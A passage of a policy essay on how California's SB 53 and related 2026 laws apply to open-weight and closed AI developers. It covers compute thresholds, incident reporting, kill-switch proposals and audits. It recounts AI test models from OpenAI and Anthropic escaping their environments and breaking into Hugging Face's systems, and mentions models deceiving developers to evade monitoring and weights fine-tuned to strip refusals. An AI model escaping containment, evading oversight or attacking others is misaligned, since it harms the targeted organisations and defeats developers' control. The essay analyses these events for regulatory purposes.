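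*More on SB 53* took the opposite view, that only computation by the developer itself counts and that companies customizing someone else's model have no duties. A reader commented below the essay that the bill contained no such exemption and asked why the original training run would not count. Under the essay's interpretation, the combined model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report about it.

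The cumulative reading leads to worse results than this odd one. If the computation used for the $50 billion firm's model counted toward the startup's total, that total would be 3.01 × 10^26 operations, and the startup would have to report incidents to the state. A hobbyist who spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning might have to as well. This would revive Li's 2024 fear that people would hesitate to build on open models. It also conflicts with the law's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

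The legislative record also supports counting only the developer's own computation. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need that access. But the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and this reading could leave nobody responsible for a frontier model, which would serve those purposes poorly.

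Curl also warned that if past computation did not count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products near the frontier on open weights with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl proposed counting all the computation behind a model but treating only companies with a substantial AI development business as frontier developers. This would cover Google but not Airbnb. The Department of Technology could recommend the change, but only the legislature could make it.

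Distillation creates another gap. A company could train a very large model for its own use, use its outputs to train a smaller one below 10^26 operations, and publish the smaller model's weights. The large model would make the company a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one. Curl suggested that officials may need to count the larger model's computation too.

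### Weights from abroad

Neither SB 53 nor the final text of SB 1047 has a clause limiting it to companies based in California or doing business there. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) addressed its advice to companies that do business in California, which is a sensible assumption about whom the state can regulate but is not wording from the law.

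A foreign lab that posts weights trained with more than 10^26 operations on a global website appears to deploy a frontier model in California, because it makes the weights available to Californians. But California courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state. A court also needs some connection between the developer and California before it can hear a case, and a free download may not be enough. Neither text makes Californians responsible for a model merely because they download it, or makes a hosting site the model's developer.

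If SB 53 did apply, a small foreign lab belonging to a large corporate group would count as a large frontier developer, because the law counts affiliates' revenue wherever they earn it. California would have difficulty collecting a penalty under either SB 53 or SB 1047 from a group with no assets in the United States. SB 53 at least makes voluntary compliance easy, since the lab could post the required documents on its website. SB 1047's audits and possible damages would have given the lab a stronger reason to avoid California's jurisdiction.

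### Where the same words create different burdens

Open and closed developers must both report an incident within 15 days "of discovering" it. An open-weight developer may never learn of an attack that a closed developer would find in its own logs. Since the deadline starts at discovery, the open-weight developer would not break the law by failing to report that attack. *SB 53 FAQs* likewise said of the earlier draft that developers would not face penalties for failing to report incidents they could not have known about.

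The same wording therefore demands less of open-weight developers here, and California gets less information about their models. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, so a victim or hosting company could supply some of the missing information. But the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and only "may" review reports from the public. Incidents involving downloaded models are the most likely to be reported by someone other than the developer.

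The rule on deception has a similar gap. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. A copy running on someone else's machine is already outside those controls. If it deceived that person, the developer would not have to report it unless the deception led to another kind of reportable incident.

"Unauthorized" modification is harder to interpret when anyone may download the weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes a published model to remove its refusals and uses the result to injure one person. The harm is too small to be a catastrophic risk and nobody lost control of the model, so the developer has to report the injury only if the fine-tuning was unauthorized.

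It makes more sense to read "unauthorized" as referring to breaches of a developer's security, since the word also applies to "access" and "exfiltration". On that reading, nothing people do to properly published weights counts as unauthorized. Another approach is to look at the licence, in which case the fine-tuning was authorized if the licence allows all modifications but may not have been if it prohibits changes made to help with violence. A developer with a strict licence would then have more to report than one that allowed anything. The choice between these readings matters only for smaller harms, because developers must report harm from a materialized catastrophic risk however it came about.

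Other duties are heavier for closed developers. They often change their hosted models, and each substantial modification requires a new transparency report. A company that publishes one set of weights and never updates them needs only one report. But it has to anticipate years of new fine-tuning methods in its risk assessment, whereas a closed developer can correct its safeguards if its first assessment proves wrong.

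A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, an honest answer might be that the developer reads outside reports, warns users and improves its next model. That answer would satisfy SB 53, which sets no minimum standard for the response. But the developer may find it embarrassing to publish beside a rival's description of round-the-clock monitoring, so the disclosure rules can put commercial pressure on open-weight developers even though they apply equally to everyone they cover.

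### Is disclosure enough when a release is permanent?

Publishing information can make a hosted model safer after release, because outsiders who read the developer's report can point out a weakness, and the company can then repair or withdraw the model. A company that releases the weights cannot recall them, so it can only apply the lesson to its next model. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public might first read about a danger on the day the weights are released.

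The law also gives California no way to intervene before the weights are released. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, which might alert officials to a dangerous capability before release. But the summaries do not have to cover what would happen if the company published the weights, and the office cannot delay publication. A rule requiring open-weight developers to publish their risk assessments some weeks in advance would have given others time to object without forbidding the release.

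Other critics wanted more than earlier notice. Winshell described the law as trading away safety and liability provisions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 was stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that it banned deployment of frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Such a ban applies at the last moment when an open-weight developer still has full control. It also brings back the uncertainty that made open-source developers fight SB 1047.

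The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends disclosure by arguing that experts do not yet agree on standards for dangerous behavior, and that reports and incident data will let legislators base later rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". Waiting for demonstrated risks works well when problems appear gradually or do limited damage, but poorly if the first demonstration is a disaster caused by weights that are already public.

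A better argument for disclosure is that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. If a closed developer reports that its new model can help novices make a weapon, officials may have several months before an open-weight model can do the same. They could use that time to strengthen other defences or pass a narrower law on releases. This works only if a closed developer reaches the capability first and reports it candidly, and if legislators act within months.

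SB 1047 could not have recalled published weights either, so its advantage over SB 53 was limited to releases it would have stopped or made safer beforehand. Legislators left open the possibility of such rules, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

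## How SB 53 has worked for open and closed developers since January 2026

SB 53 has given open-weight and closed developers the same duties since 1 January 2026. In practice, they have probably applied mostly to closed developers, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the best-known open-weight models used far fewer. The law's first serious test also involved closed models, which OpenAI was still testing internally.

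### Which open-weight models pass the threshold

Developers of open-weight models often publish two figures that allow a rough estimate of training computation: how many parameters the model uses for each token, and how many tokens it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

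6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same formula works for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b comes from OpenAI's figure for chip hours.

| Open-weight model | Released | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 8% |
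| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

All three models came out before SB 53 took effect, and newer ones may well have used more computation. But a successor to DeepSeek-V3 would have to use thirty times as much as DeepSeek-V3 did to reach the threshold. The threshold also excluded most closed models, at least at first. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models of any kind above it. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027 suggests that the number has grown quickly since.

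Some developers don't publish enough for outsiders to rule out that one of their models has passed 10^26 operations. Alibaba, whose Qwen models Curl discussed in Lawfare, is one example. Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia each earn far more than $500 million a year, so any of them would have to meet the law's full set of duties for the first open-weight model it trained past 10^26 operations, provided California could enforce the law against that company.

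An open-weight model can fall outside the law even if it is about as capable as a closed model that the law covers. As the Working Group warned, developers need less computation each year to reach a given ability. If open-weight developers can match last year's frontier models with a tenth of the computation those models took, their models will continue to fall below the law's computation threshold.

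This practical exemption helps open-weight developers a lot, but it wasn't a concession to them. Wiener put the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 before anyone had objected to the bill, and SB 53 kept it.

A closed developer could also publish the weights of an older model, such as xAI's Grok-3, which is above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a company could argue that a model it had sold access to for a year was neither new nor substantially modified. The company would then give up control of the weights without publishing a new report.

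### Why paperwork is weak evidence of the law's effect

Several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were publishing safety documents before SB 53 required them, so the law may have had little influence on a framework that one of them posted in 2026. Stronger evidence of the law's effect would be a company publishing its first framework, or delaying an open release because of the risks it found in its own assessment. Such a delay would be hard for outsiders to detect, because a company doesn't have to explain why it keeps its weights private.

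The risk summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential. The office's first yearly report on safety incidents is not due until 2027. SB 53 requires the office to combine and anonymize the information, so the report may not show whether the incidents involved open-weight or closed models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these events triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

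The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising, because three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company would not normally cause any of these harms.

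The remaining category, deception, comes closest to covering models that escape a test environment and attack another company. However, escaping a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, and the state evidently did not think the attack fit.

Hugging Face opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly to protect open-weight developers, and two years later a closed developer's models attacked the company. The attack doesn't show that open-weight models are safer, because a model can escape from any laboratory that trains it, including one that plans to publish the weights. Before release, both kinds of developer are equally able to monitor a model and shut it down.

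If anything, the episode should worry people who rely on testing before an open release. Constantin reported that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could still fix or withdraw those models once it understood the problem. An open-weight developer that missed the same behaviour for as long might discover it only after publishing the weights, when it could no longer withdraw them.

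### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen the original bill and that it was a mistake to enact a law that missed the attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is probably right about reporting.

SB 1047's final text would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack raised the risk of a mass-casualty event, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the attack than it had under SB 53.

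By then, SB 1047's reporting duty covered only models the developer controlled, so open-weight developers had little reason to oppose it. The main open-source organizations also hadn't registered a position when legislators narrowed SB 53's list of reportable incidents in 2025. It is therefore hard to blame open-source objections for the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

The attack also doesn't much help Wiener's case for the parts of SB 1047 that open-source developers did fight. Holding developers responsible for modified copies of their models has no bearing on models that were still inside OpenAI. The requirement that developers be able to shut their models down might have mattered, but a developer has to notice that something is wrong before it can shut a model down.

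### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Constantin called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law and said the company had once fought it, though OpenAI had not registered as an opponent.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor the models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development so that the model could not get around the developer's internal controls.

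An open-weight developer could do all of this and then publish the weights. The proposal applies while the developer still holds the only copies, so it avoids the problem that made SB 1047's original shutdown rule impossible to follow. It would cost small laboratories money, but the cost would not depend on whether they planned to release a model openly.

The definition is narrow, however. It closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would exclude a model that escaped and did other damage, such as disabling a company's machines without exposing data. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the request. It began rewriting its safety rules after the attack, and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors.

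### Auditing laws without a duty to hire an auditor

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organizations to assess AI models. AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the laws.

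These laws regulate auditors but do not appear to require frontier developers to hire them. Nine days later, Newsom asked for advice on whether large developers should have to accept independent verification, which suggests that the laws he had just signed did not require it. So California still did not require the yearly audits that Wiener gave up in 2025, although it was now preparing people to carry them out.

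An audit under these laws examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The developer keeps these even after publishing a model's weights, so an auditor could assess an open-weight developer in much the same way as a closed one. But the auditor's findings about safeguards would go out of date faster if people began modifying the model the day after its release.

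The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because national and international auditing standards were still developing. Its objection applied to both open and closed developers. OpenAI supported the bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Requirements based strictly on capability could create more work for open-weight developers than SB 53 has, because they might cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

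### The kill switch returns

On 18 September, Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider four ideas:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
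- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include more cases of lost control

Some of Newsom's order came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributed his change of position to growing public alarm after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Several industry leaders had also endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. Newsom was a likely presidential candidate, so supporting safety rules may have become more useful to him than it was in 2024.

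The order does not mention open-weight models. It proposes that an independent organization verify "on an ongoing basis" that the kill switch works. No auditor could certify that the switch works on downloaded copies. If legislators did not limit the requirement to models under the developer's control, they would repeat the mistake in SB 1047's first draft.

In September 2024, Newsom expressed concern about SB 1047's "chilling effect" on the open-source community. If the difficulty of shutting down published models had been a leading reason for his veto, he might have been expected to mention it when he revived the idea of a shutdown switch. His silence is only slight evidence against that explanation, because he was asking experts whether a switch was feasible and they could raise the problem themselves. Like his 2024 veto message, the order notes near the beginning that California is home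 to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented them as next steps towards mandatory safety standards. The recommendations would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they considered dangerous, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). They would also require independent auditors to test models.

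Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reported that the proposed shutdown power would involve several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. Developers would have to report most safety incidents to the state within 48 hours instead of 15 days, while the limit for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours.

A layered system could suit open-weight models better than a shutdown switch held by the developer. Without the developer's help, the state could order a cloud company to cut off machines running a dangerous copy, or ask a hosting site to stop distributing it. But, as with SB 1047's similar duty for very large computing clusters, the system would not reach copies running on small office servers or abroad.

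The shorter reporting deadline would matter less to open-weight developers if the clock still started only when a developer discovered an incident.

SB 53's 15-day deadline was still in force when Newsom published these proposals, and the changes needed legislation. Kuang reported that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September. His term ends in early January 2027, so the next governor may decide whether California gets a kill switch and whether it covers open-weight models.

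### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the same week Newsom released the recommendations. According to Newsweek, Bonta alleged that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place.

The lawsuit's claim about misleading the public resembles SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California's general consumer protection law also prohibits deception, and an allegation of poor safeguards sounds more like ordinary negligence. So the lawsuit alone is not evidence that California is enforcing SB 53. An event below SB 53's reporting threshold can still expose a developer to a lawsuit on other grounds.

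Wiener made a similar point in 2024, when he argued that developers faced liability under existing law. An open-weight developer could also face such a suit if its model escaped during testing. The case is a weaker guide to what would happen if a stranger misused published weights, because OpenAI controlled the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### New York and Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law in July 2026, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows SB 53 and the revised version of New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement in all three states' laws.

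By contrast, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that states still disagreed on important definitions and on which developers to cover. It also compared bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, which helps explain why the two accounts differ.

Because their definitions are so similar to California's, New York and Illinois probably treat open-weight models much as California does, applying the same duties above the same kind of threshold whether or not a developer publishes the weights. New York nearly took a different approach in the 2025 version of its RAISE Act, which banned risky releases, but the later overhaul brought the act much closer to SB 53.

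*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls required transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also defends SB 53 as a first step, but argues that California needs stronger independent assessment and fuller incident reports. Its contributors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's Working Group and now works at Anthropic. The report treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to decide. That decision matters more to open-weight developers than the wording of any single duty, since most of them may not yet have had to comply with the law.

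Unlike California, Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement that Wiener dropped from SB 53. A company that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold would have to pay for the same audit as a closed competitor, even if it earned nothing from the model.
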